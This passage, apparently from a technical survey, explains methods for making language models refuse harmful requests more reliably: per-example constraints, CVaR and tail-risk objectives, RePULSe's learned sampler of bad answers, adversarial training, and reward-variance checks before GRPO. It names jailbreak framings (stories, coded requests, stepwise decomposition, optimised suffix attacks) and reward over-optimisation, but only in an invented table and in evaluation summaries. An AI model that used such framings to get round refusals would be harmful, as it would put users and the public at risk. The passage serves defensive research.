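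| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B, safe answers compensate for unsafe ones in the average. The average cost is far below the limit, yet the cost model rates more than 9% of the answers as unsafe. RePO reduces that share to about 4%, so it doesn't enforce its limit on every answer either. GPT-4 still judged 28% of RePO's answers unsafe.

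RePO also lowered the average cost more than Safe RLHF did, so part of its advantage may come from stronger pressure against harm in general. A separate experiment better isolates the effect of safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make the model any safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

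RePO still uses a single λ for all prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives each training example its own multiplier λᵢ, which grows while the model keeps failing on that example. The method uses supervised fine-tuning to keep the model close to a helpful reference model, while requiring the probability of a refusal to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe one. These probabilities have usable gradients, so training doesn't need sampled answers.

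In the simplest version, each multiplier grows by a multiple of its own violation vᵢ, the amount by which example i exceeds its limit. But a neural network is not a convex problem, and there the best multipliers may not lead to a good model. Hounie and colleagues therefore use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty. The weight on the gradient of example i becomes

max(0, λᵢ + 2a·vᵢ)

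where a is a fixed constant. With λᵢ = 1 and a = 2, a violation of 0.1 has a weight of 1.4 and a violation of 0.5 has a weight of 3. An example that meets its limit by 0.25 or more has no weight, so training doesn't spend effort on making it even safer.

Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because someone mislabelled a safe prompt as unsafe. An optional relaxation lets each example exceed its limit by an amount uᵢ, but adds a penalty proportional to the average of uᵢ², so large excesses are penalised much more heavily than small ones.

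For the safety experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe exchanges. The average loss among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with individual limits, 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The model with individual limits refused every held-out unsafe prompt and lost 5% on a test of ordinary instruction-following, while other methods lost 9% to reach the same refusal rate. On a different set of prompts, 96% of its answers were harmless according to a cost model, compared with 53% and 78% for two strengths of average limit. The 78% result varied by 30 points, and that model had also drifted much further from the reference.

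Hounie and colleagues also tested whether a stricter average limit or a higher fixed penalty would have been enough in a search-ranking task. Each change reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged, as in the example with two prompts.

Each multiplier belongs to one training example, so a new prompt has none. The test results suggest that the improvement carries over to similar prompts, but Hounie and colleagues give no bound on how well it does so. Multipliers also cannot adjust for failures missing from the data.

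### The worst fraction of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, puts the rare bad outcomes into the objective itself. Choose a risk level α, such as 1%. Let q be the reward that separates the worst share α of answers from the rest. Then

CVaR_α = average of R over the answers with R ≤ q

Suppose eight of ten answers have a reward of 1, one has −2 and one has −6. The ordinary average is 0, but the average over the worst fifth is −4 and over the worst tenth is −6. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst outcome.

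Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, give the gradient estimate for a batch of B answers. When the answers come from the current model, it is

∇CVaR_α ≈ (1/(αB)) · Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) · ∇log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), summed over answers with Rᵢ ≤ q̂

where q̂ is the threshold estimated from the batch. This is the score-function estimator with most of the batch discarded. In the example with α = 20%, q̂ is −2. The answer with a reward of −2 gets a factor of zero, the answer with −6 gets (−6 + 2)/(0.2 × 10) = −2, and the eight good answers contribute nothing. No factor is ever positive, so every update makes bad answers less likely without indicating what should replace them.

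The estimate needs very large batches when α is small. The worst 1% of a batch of 128 is 1.28 answers, so the threshold q̂ is the second-lowest reward and only the worst answer affects the update. In a batch of 100 or fewer, the lowest reward is the threshold and the gradient is zero. To get about 30 useful answers per update, a developer would need to sample 3,000 answers for the worst 1%, or 300,000 for the worst 0.01%.

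Yes/no verdicts can also leave the model with no training signal even when it fails often. Suppose a failure scores 0, a success scores 1 and 3% of answers fail. With α = 1%, the worst 1% of answers all score 0 and the threshold is also 0, so every factor is 0. CVaR has a slope only once the failure rate p is below α, where it equals 1 − p/α. So either the judge has to grade how bad a failure is, or α has to stay above the failure rate and come down as the model improves.

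Chaudhary and colleagues lower the risk level gradually for a related reason. A model trained only on its worst answers early on has no successes to learn from. They begin with a model fine-tuned on positive text and use whole batches at first. They then shrink the part of the batch that counts, at a constant rate, until only the worst answers remain. They tested this on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and toxic internet comments in a non-toxic one.

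They report that the method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, most clearly on the most negative or toxic prompts. Their examples also show that the reward does not measure whether the text makes sense. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". The sentiment score rose from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69 for the continuation, although the result hardly makes sense as a review.

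A model trained this way is tied to one risk level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can ask for more or less caution later. They avoid sorting the batch by using an equivalent definition:

CVaR_α = max over t of ( t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / α )

In the example with ten answers, t = −2 gives −2 − 0.4/0.2 = −4, as before. A small network predicts the threshold t for each prompt and risk level, and trains together with the model. The chosen α adjusts a few of the model's parameters. This adds about 1% to the model's size and 8% to its training time.

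Liu and colleagues mainly trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at the levels in between. The table shows their results on harmful requests from the Safe RLHF data. Each number is the average safety score over the worst share of answers, and higher is better. The trained models' scores vary by about 0.2 between runs.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
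|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Trained at α = 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained at α = 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single adjustable model comes very close to the separately trained ones, but so does the model trained at 10%, whichever level the test uses. There was therefore little reason to adjust the risk level on this task. The more informative result for safety is the difference between the two fixed levels: the worst fifth scored 8.48 after training on the worst tenth, compared with 5.57 after training at the other level.

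Both the training and the scores in the table relied on a learned cost model. When an independent model, Gemma 4, was the judge, the adjustable model was also close to the separate ones, which won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons on this task. The objective takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so safe prompts can again offset unsafe ones. The worst tenth of answers is also far more common than the one-in-a-million failures that matter for a widely used system.

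Extreme value theory offers a way to reach further into the tail without more samples. It models the losses above a moderately high threshold u with a standard curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, and extrapolates. If b is the scale of that curve, ξ its shape, and k the share of losses above u divided by the target share, then

CVaR ≈ u + b/(1 − ξ) · [ 1 + (k^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

For ξ = 0 this becomes u + b(1 + ln k). Suppose 10% of losses exceed u = 5 and b = 1. The average loss in the worst 1% is then about 5 + 1 + ln 10 = 8.3. In a batch of 128, this estimate uses about 13 losses, while the direct method uses one. But the result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. With ξ = 0.3 the same calculation gives 11.2, and it is hard to tell the two shapes apart from only 13 losses.

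Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, made this estimate usable for neural networks. An earlier version needed a separate evaluation for every parameter, while theirs computes the whole gradient by backpropagation. If a statistical test finds no threshold above which the curve fits, the method uses the ordinary CVaR estimate instead. They tested the method on hedging, in which a network trades to offset financial losses. Under normal conditions, the trained network behaved much like one trained with ordinary CVaR, and in extreme scenarios its losses were lower, whatever the size of the training sample.

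Their gradient requires losses that change smoothly with the network's weights, and the score of a sampled text doesn't. Even with a different estimator, the extrapolation relies on extreme failures continuing the pattern of milder ones. That is plausible for financial losses, but a model's mildly rude answers may be very weak evidence of how often it would give instructions for a weapon.

### Learning to find rare bad answers

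CVaR training gives bad answers more weight, but only when the model produces them. As the model improves, bad answers become rarer, so training has fewer chances to suppress them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that addresses this by training a second model to produce the answers that the first should avoid.

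The second model aims at the distribution

b(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · e^(−k·r(y))

which favours answers that have a low reward and that the main model might still give. Suppose the main model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, with a reward of 5, and otherwise gives a harmful answer with a reward of −5. With k = 1, harmful answers make up about 96% of b. Sampling from the main model would find one in a thousand.

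Each training step draws one set of answers from each model. The main model's own answers provide an ordinary reinforcement-learning update. The second model's answers provide an extra term that lowers the probability of bad ones:

θ ← θ + η · ( ∇J(θ) − c · average over b of ∇log π(y | x) )

The constant c sets the strength of the extra term. Because the second model matches b only approximately, Zhao and colleagues weight each of its answers by the ratio of the answer's probability under b to its probability under the second model. They also train the second model to cover many kinds of bad answers, since a model that reliably produced only one kind would leave the others unaffected.

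In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. With so few possible answers, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

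They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they had set by reading examples. Every method was allowed to sample the same number of answers, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. At low rates of bad answers, it still achieved a better balance between those rates and the average reward, which included a penalty for drift. A version that drew its bad answers from the main model did worse, so the learned sampler seems to matter.

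These runs were close to the point where further training brings little improvement, which suits a method that makes fewer updates. With a weaker penalty for drift, learning took longer, and RePULSe fell far behind ordinary training that had made more updates. The answers were also short, at most 20 tokens for the smaller model and 100 for the larger. A stronger starting model might also cause difficulties, because the second model has few examples to learn from if the starting model almost never misbehaves. At larger scale, the second model would be a capable system trained to give harmful answers, and the developer would have to protect it from theft.

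RePULSe makes failures rarer without establishing how rare they have become, which is a separate measurement on the finished model.

### The worst case over all wordings

RePULSe searches for bad answers to given prompts. Adversarial training searches for the prompts, and has the objective

minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(θ, x′) ]

Here S(x) contains every wording of the request x, and ℓ is a loss that is high when the model gives a harmful answer. The inner maximisation finds the wording with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation trains the model on that wording. A failure on one wording in a million therefore raises the objective as much as equally bad failures on all of them.

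Once the inner search has chosen a wording, the outer step is ordinary training. The search is difficult because text is discrete. Gradient methods move by small steps, but there is no word a tenth of the way from "how" to "why", so the loss has no slope to follow from one prompt to another. There are also far too many prompts to list, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ strings.

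In one approach, people, automated attacks or another language model search for harmful prompts that the current model answers unsafely. The developer trains the model to answer them safely, and the search starts again. Every training case is real text that a user could send, and any judge can score the answers. Zhao and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind sample answers from the model being trained and keep the bad ones, so a learned sampler could supply more failures for each prompt.

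However, the search finds only the worst of the wordings it tries, so a falling loss may mean the model has become safer, or only that the search no longer succeeds. TAR, the defence against later fine-tuning, had a similar weakness.

The other approach moves the search inside the network. After its first layers, the model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers h, and numbers can change gradually. Training looks for a small disturbance δ, with a length of at most ε, that makes the loss as high as possible:

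minimise over θ: average over x of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, h + δ) ]

The rest of the network is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to h. For a small ε, the most harmful disturbance of length ε points along g and raises the loss by about ε·|g|. If g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the disturbance is (0.06, 0.08) and the loss rises by about 0.5.

| | Training on found prompts | Training on internal disturbances |
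|---|---|---|
| Inner search | Proposes and tests whole prompts | Follows a gradient |
| Typical cost | Many runs of the model for each prompt | A few extra passes for each update |
| Loss | Any judge's verdict | Must be differentiable, such as the log-probability of a refusal |
| Cases covered | Real text, but only what the search finds | All small changes to the representation, including many that no text produces |
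| Main gap | Wordings unlike those found | Wordings whose representation lies further away than ε |

Neither version solves the original problem. A disturbance of length ε may not correspond to any possible prompt, in which case training makes the model cautious about inputs it will never receive. A request written in another language or as a story may also have a representation much further than ε from that of the plain request. A larger ε covers more of these requests, but it eventually reaches the representations of harmless ones, and the model starts to refuse them. Limits on refusing safe prompts, like those of Hounie and colleagues, can help control this. The losses are also imperfect guides, as Awasthi and colleagues proved for classifiers.

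Zhao and colleagues tested the robustness of their two chat models with an automated attack that adds an optimised string to a prompt. They attacked ten held-out prompts, sampled 1,000 answers to each altered prompt, and counted the attack as successful if even one answer was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, although its extra term concerns bad answers and involves no search for prompts. With only ten prompts and one type of attack, this is weak evidence, and a stronger attack might succeed on the prompts where this one failed.

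## Checking for a learning signal before training

A reward can describe the wanted behaviour exactly and still give a model nothing to learn from. If a model complies with a dangerous request every time, a judge that rewards only refusals gives every answer 0, so the rewards provide no basis for making one answer more probable than another. Developers can find such prompts before training by sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting model and checking how much their rewards differ.

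### How equal rewards remove the gradient

In the refusal example, where p = σ(w) is the probability of refusing, the average reward has a slope of p(1 − p), while the supervised fine-tuning objective has a slope of 1 − p. At p = 0.01, the slopes are 0.0099 and 0.99. At p = 0.99, they are 0.0099 and 0.01, both small because the system has little left to learn. The reinforcement learning signal is therefore as weak for a system that almost always complies as for one that almost always refuses.

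With rewards of 1 and 0, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward. The standard deviation s is its square root. The 2023 theorem of Razin and colleagues extends this link to language models generally. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient of the average reward J for one prompt satisfies

|∇J(θ)| ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

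where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If every answer to a prompt scores −1, the gradient is zero, and the same is true if every answer scores 0.9.

The proof splits answers by whether their reward is within a distance c of the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, answers outside that range have a total probability of at most s²/c², so they add at most 4Lγ · s²/c² to the gradient. Within the range, only deviations from the average count, because a reward shared by all answers adds nothing, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. These deviations add at most 2Lγ · c. Setting c = s^(2/3) makes both bounds proportional to s^(2/3), and their sum is 6Lγ · s^(2/3).

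The bound is loose. In the refusal example at p = 0.01, L and γ are both 1 and s is about 0.1, so the bound is 1.3, while the actual slope is 0.0099. For an answer of 500 tokens with γ = 1, the bound is below 1 only when s is under about 0.000006. The theorem shows that the gradient vanishes as the rewards become equal, but it doesn't give developers a practical threshold for s.

Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient of a whole batch, which doesn't help prompts whose gradients are small compared with the others. If one prompt contributes a gradient of 0.25 and another 0.0099, the first is still about 25 times as large after both are rescaled by the same factor. PPO has the same weakness, because its gradient equals the gradient of the average reward at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy changes little.

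Researchers already knew that gradients vanish when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Language models rarely do that, but the theorem also covers a model that complies with a dangerous request in many different ways and gets a reward of 0 each time.

### Tests on text-generation tasks

To see how common the problem is, Razin and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They took 5,000 training inputs from each dataset, sampled ten outputs per input and recorded the rewards. In three of the seven datasets, many inputs had almost no variation in reward even though their average reward was low. In one of the three, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage of text. Before training, the models often continued the passage instead, so nearly all their outputs earned the same low reward.

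They then trained the models and compared the initial standard deviation of each input's reward with how much its average reward changed. On NarrativeQA, the correlation was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in one sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16. On these two datasets, reinforcement learning changed the average reward less for inputs with little initial variation in reward, while supervised fine-tuning affected inputs more evenly. On a dataset of film reviews, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods, because most inputs with little variation already had high rewards. Across the seven datasets, reinforcement learning fell further behind supervised fine-tuning on those where more inputs had little variation in reward.

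These correlations don't identify the cause. A language model has very many possible answers, so reinforcement learning might have failed because the samples gave a poor estimate of the gradient. The controlled experiments with small classifiers rule out that explanation because they used exact gradients. In one version, the examples without variation started with a fairly high average reward, and reinforcement learning still could not raise it to the maximum. This agrees with the theorem, which does not involve the average reward.

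### Accurate judges that teach slowly

The 2023 experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the work to reward models. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, as in this invented example:

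| Answer | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.502 | 1 |
| Vague answer | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0.500 | 0.2 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs of answers correctly, while reward model B wrongly ranks harmful instructions above a vague answer. Suppose the policy gives each answer a third of the time and has one adjustable number per answer. The slope of the average reward with respect to an answer's number is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. For refusal, this slope is 0.0003 under A and 0.2 under B, so training with B initially raises the refusal rate about 600 times as fast as training with A.

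Razin and colleagues proved that, for policies of this simple kind and any starting point, training with some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. They add that at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models raise the true reward quickly and others slowly, so the result doesn't justify choosing inaccurate ones.

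Another of their theorems covers ordinary language models. If v is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to v^(−1/3). Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum ten times as long. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient also changes slowly. The earlier theorem did not rule out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly.

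In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judgement to supply the "true" reward. The policy was Pythia-2.8B. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt. They normalised all the rewards to a common overall scale before comparing variances.

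| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

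The true reward rose much more slowly with the shrunken version than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is the over-optimisation described earlier.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the true reward, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, the correlation with the rise in the true reward was 0.41 for variance alone and 0.89 for the combination. Each comparison involved only a handful of reward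 models, so these figures are rough, but the combination had the higher correlation both times.

The shrunken reward may matter less under GRPO. These runs used RLOO, a related method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would cancel most of a thousandfold shrinkage within a prompt, but it cannot create a difference between answers that receive equal rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not fix the problem, because it enlarges the sampling noise as much as the gradient. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, this rescaling did not change the trends.

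The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one judge gives full marks only to refusals that offer a safe alternative, and another only to one-sentence refusals. A policy that never offers alternatives gets no signal from the first judge but may learn quickly from the second. Razin and colleagues proved a formal version of this and tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model that produced the largest rise in true reward varied between policies. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own reward. However, it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

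A developer choosing a safety judge should therefore test it on answers from the model that will be trained, because tests on other answers can overstate its accuracy. The reward model trained without any of the policy's own answers was 76.2% accurate on the dataset's answers but only 58.7% accurate on the policy's.

### Uniform groups in GRPO

For GRPO with yes/no rewards, an exact formula connects the size of an update to the rewards in a group. It comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers pass, the update for that prompt is

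σ_G · (s₊ − s₋), with σ_G = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the answers that passed, s₋ is the average over those that failed, and σ_G is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example with two passes among eight answers, the advantages were 1.73 and −0.58. The two passes contribute 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.433 times s₊, and the six failures contribute 6 × (−0.58)/8 = −0.433 times s₋. The value 0.433 is σ_G for this group.

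Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the factor would be σ_G². In groups of eight, the two versions compare as follows:

| Passes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor with the division | 0 | 0.331 | 0.433 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Factor without it | 0 | 0.109 | 0.188 | 0.234 | 0.250 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more relative weight, but a group with no successes gives no update with or without the division. The identity holds for the first update after sampling and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. The length of s₊ − s₋ also varies between prompts, so the standard deviation scales the update but doesn't fully determine its size.

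A group is uniform if all its answers pass or all fail. If the answers are independent and each passes with probability p, this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

The same percentages apply to success rates of 99.9%, 99%, 95% and 90%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives the success rate below which most groups are uniform as 16% for groups of 4, 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size roughly halves this threshold, so a developer whose model refuses once in 10,000 answers would need groups of about 7,000 answers for half of the groups to contain a refusal.

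Uniform groups are common in real data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with 64 recorded attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. Their formula puts the share of uniform groups at 44% for groups of 8 and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so assuming independent answers causes little error here.

They also conclude that 11.2% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, because the model solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. The data don't establish this. If the model solves a problem 4.6% of the time, it still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 64 times in a row, and larger groups would sometimes include a success.

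None of these experiments involved training a model to refuse harmful requests. The formula for uniform groups applies to refusals, since it requires only yes/no rewards and independent answers, but the measured percentages and correlations come from other tasks and may not hold for refusals.

### A check before training

These results lead to a check that a developer can run before any training:

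1. Sample each training prompt many times from the starting model, with the same settings that training will use.
2. Score every answer with the judge that will supply the reward.
3. Tabulate the success rate and the reward variance for each prompt.
4. Separate the prompts on which every answer fails from those on which every answer passes.
5. Score some answers again to estimate how much of the variance is judge noise.

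The sampling settings matter because a model that always gives its most likely answer produces no variation, even if random sampling during training would produce plenty. A success rate measured without random sampling is weak evidence about the signal GRPO will receive.

Step 4 is necessary because prompts that always fail and prompts that always pass both have zero variance. A developer can usually drop most of the prompts that always pass, keeping some to check that the model still handles them. The prompts that always fail may be the ones the developer wanted to train on, and deleting them would make the data look better without fixing the failures.

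Aphale and Liu used this kind of check to choose coding problems for GRPO. They took 16 answers to each problem from one version of the model, ran automatic tests on them, and kept problems with 1 to 14 passes. This left 1,096 problems for one of their two models. Sixteen answers are enough for a rough filter, but the filter discards many problems that could have provided a signal. A problem with a true success rate of 5%, for example, would have no passes 44% of the time.

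The number of samples needed follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If an event has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives roughly 3/p for small p:

| Probability of the event | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

By the same rule, if none of n answers passes, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A model that never refuses in 64 answers could therefore still have a refusal rate of more than 4%, which would be a usable starting point.

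Judge noise can make a prompt seem more useful for training than it is. Suppose a model never refuses a request, but the judge mistakes 1% of harmful answers for refusals. About 8% of groups of eight answers will then contain at least one false pass. If there is only one, GRPO gives that harmful answer an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and training makes the answer more probable.

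Scoring the same answers a second time reveals random mistakes, because a judge that errs at random once in 100 answers will seldom make the same mistake twice. Rescoring is most useful for the rare passes on prompts where almost every answer fails. If the judge is a model that returns the same verdict every time, the developer can reword the judge's instructions before rescoring. Rescoring cannot find mistakes that the judge makes consistently, so people should also read some of the passes.

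For graded scores, scoring each answer twice gives an estimate of how much of the reward variance is error. If the errors in the two scorings are independent, the difference between the scores has twice the variance of a single error. Suppose the rewards for a prompt have a variance of 0.0025 and the differences between first and second scores have a variance of 0.004. The error variance is then 0.002, so real differences between answers account for 0.0005, a fifth of the total.

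Graded scores are rarely exactly equal, so counting uniform groups may not reveal a problem under GRPO. Scores of 81, 79, 80 and 80 produce the same advantages as scores of 90, 70, 80 and 80. If the small differences are noise, GRPO still turns them into updates of normal size.

Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, where they trained models to follow complex instructions using scores from 0 to 100. They point out that when a prompt is too easy or too hard for the current policy, its answers are too similar in quality for even a good judge to separate. Their test, which uses less compute, shows a language model two answers to each prompt and asks whether they are indistinguishable in quality. The prompts it picked out did have less variation in reward across a full group of answers. However, the test also checks that neither answer has serious weaknesses,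 so it mainly finds prompts that are too easy. A developer would have to ask a different question to find requests that a model always answers harmfully.

### An invented refusal data set

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has 1,000 harmful requests, samples 64 answers to each from the starting model and counts refusals as passes. For simplicity, the model refuses all requests of the same type at the same rate.

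| Type of request (invented data) | Prompts | Refusals | Reward variance | Uniform groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous | 500 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 96% |
| Dangerous, with a plausible excuse | 200 | 60% | 0.240 | 2% |
| Split into innocent-looking steps | 100 | 10% | 0.090 | 43% |
| Told as a story | 100 | 1% | 0.010 | 92% |
| Written in a code | 100 | None in 6,400 answers | 0 | About 100% |

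The model refuses 63% of the time overall. If it refused every prompt at that rate, only 2.5% of groups of eight would be uniform, but the actual average is 72%. Using an average success rate always underestimates the share of uniform groups when success rates differ between prompts, because the curve p^G + (1 − p)^G bends upwards. Aphale and Liu apply the formula to averages over many problems, so their estimates are probably too low as well.

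One pass through the 1,000 prompts produces about 281 groups with mixed results. About 197 of these come from requests with an excuse, 57 from requests split into steps, 20 from plainly dangerous requests, 8 from stories and none from coded requests. Training would therefore mostly improve the model on requests that it already refuses more than half the time. The average reward might rise clearly while the model's behaviour on stories and coded requests hardly changed.

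The table shows a clear difference between the stories and the coded requests, but 64 answers per prompt are too few to tell many individual prompts apart. About 53 of the 100 stories would show no refusal in 64 answers, just like every coded request. Bringing these 153 prompts up to 300 answers each would require about 36,000 more answers and leave only about five stories without a refusal. With no refusals in 6,400 answers, the coded requests have an average refusal rate below about 0.05%, although a few individual prompts could have a higher rate.

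If the judge had counted 32 of the 6,400 answers to coded requests as refusals, the 0.5% success rate would suggest a weak but usable signal. If rescoring reverses nearly all 32 verdicts, they were random mistakes. If the verdicts stand, the developer should read the answers, because the model may have failed to decode the request and replied with nonsense that the judge accepts as harmless. Training on those answers would reward the model for misunderstanding the request, and a later model that could read the code might comply.

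The first round of the check uses 64,000 answers, more than three times the 19,200 responses in Latif and colleagues' GRPO run. A developer with a small budget can first test a random selection of prompts from each type, then sample more answers only where all the answers pass or all fail.

### What a signal does not guarantee

A model that learns only from the rewards of its own answers needs those rewards to vary, but variation doesn't ensure that it will learn. Aphale and Liu give an example from code generation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. Before GRPO, the average success rate rose with the length of fine-tuning, from 15.1% to 18.7%. By the formula, 19% of groups should have been uniform at the start for the version with the longest fine-tuning, compared with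 27% for the version with the shortest.

The version with the longest fine-tuning nevertheless did worse. Aphale and Liu tracked how often at least one of ten answers was correct. Averaged over three runs, the best value during GRPO was 80.6% for the version with the shortest fine-tuning and 48.1% for the one with the longest. The gap was much smaller in a larger evaluation after training, at 59.7% and 55.3%. In one run, the success rate of the longest-tuned version dropped to 2% by step 200, when about 85% of groups would be uniform. The check describes only the starting model, and training can remove a signal that was there at the start.

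Aphale and Liu suggest also measuring the entropy of the starting model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. Lower entropy before GRPO generally went with worse results, but their proposed cutoff was imprecise. In the run they used to set the cutoff, it flagged the second-best of the five versions and cleared the second-worst.

Another test shows the limits of both measurements more clearly. Aphale and Liu repeated the longest fine-tuning with label smoothing, which raises entropy by spreading a little of the target probability over all tokens. The success rate before GRPO was 60%, the highest in the study, so by the formula less than 2% of groups would be uniform. Yet during GRPO, the share of cases with at least one correct answer in ten peaked at 21.4%, the lowest result in the study. They ran this version only once. They attribute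 the result to smoothing adding randomness to tokens unrelated to a correct solution, but this doesn't fully explain why a model that had succeeded so often deteriorated.

Conversely, the model may still improve on a prompt with no variation in reward. All prompts share the same parameters, so training on requests with an excuse might also teach the model to refuse story requests. The 2025 theorem allows for this because its minimum training time depends on the reward variance averaged over all training prompts. Evolution strategies can also find successes that sampling misses, as they did for the smallest model in the arithmetic experiments. Even if the model never passes on a prompt in thousands of samples, supervised fine-tuning on a few written refusals may teach it to refuse.

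## Repairing an objective that gives no signal

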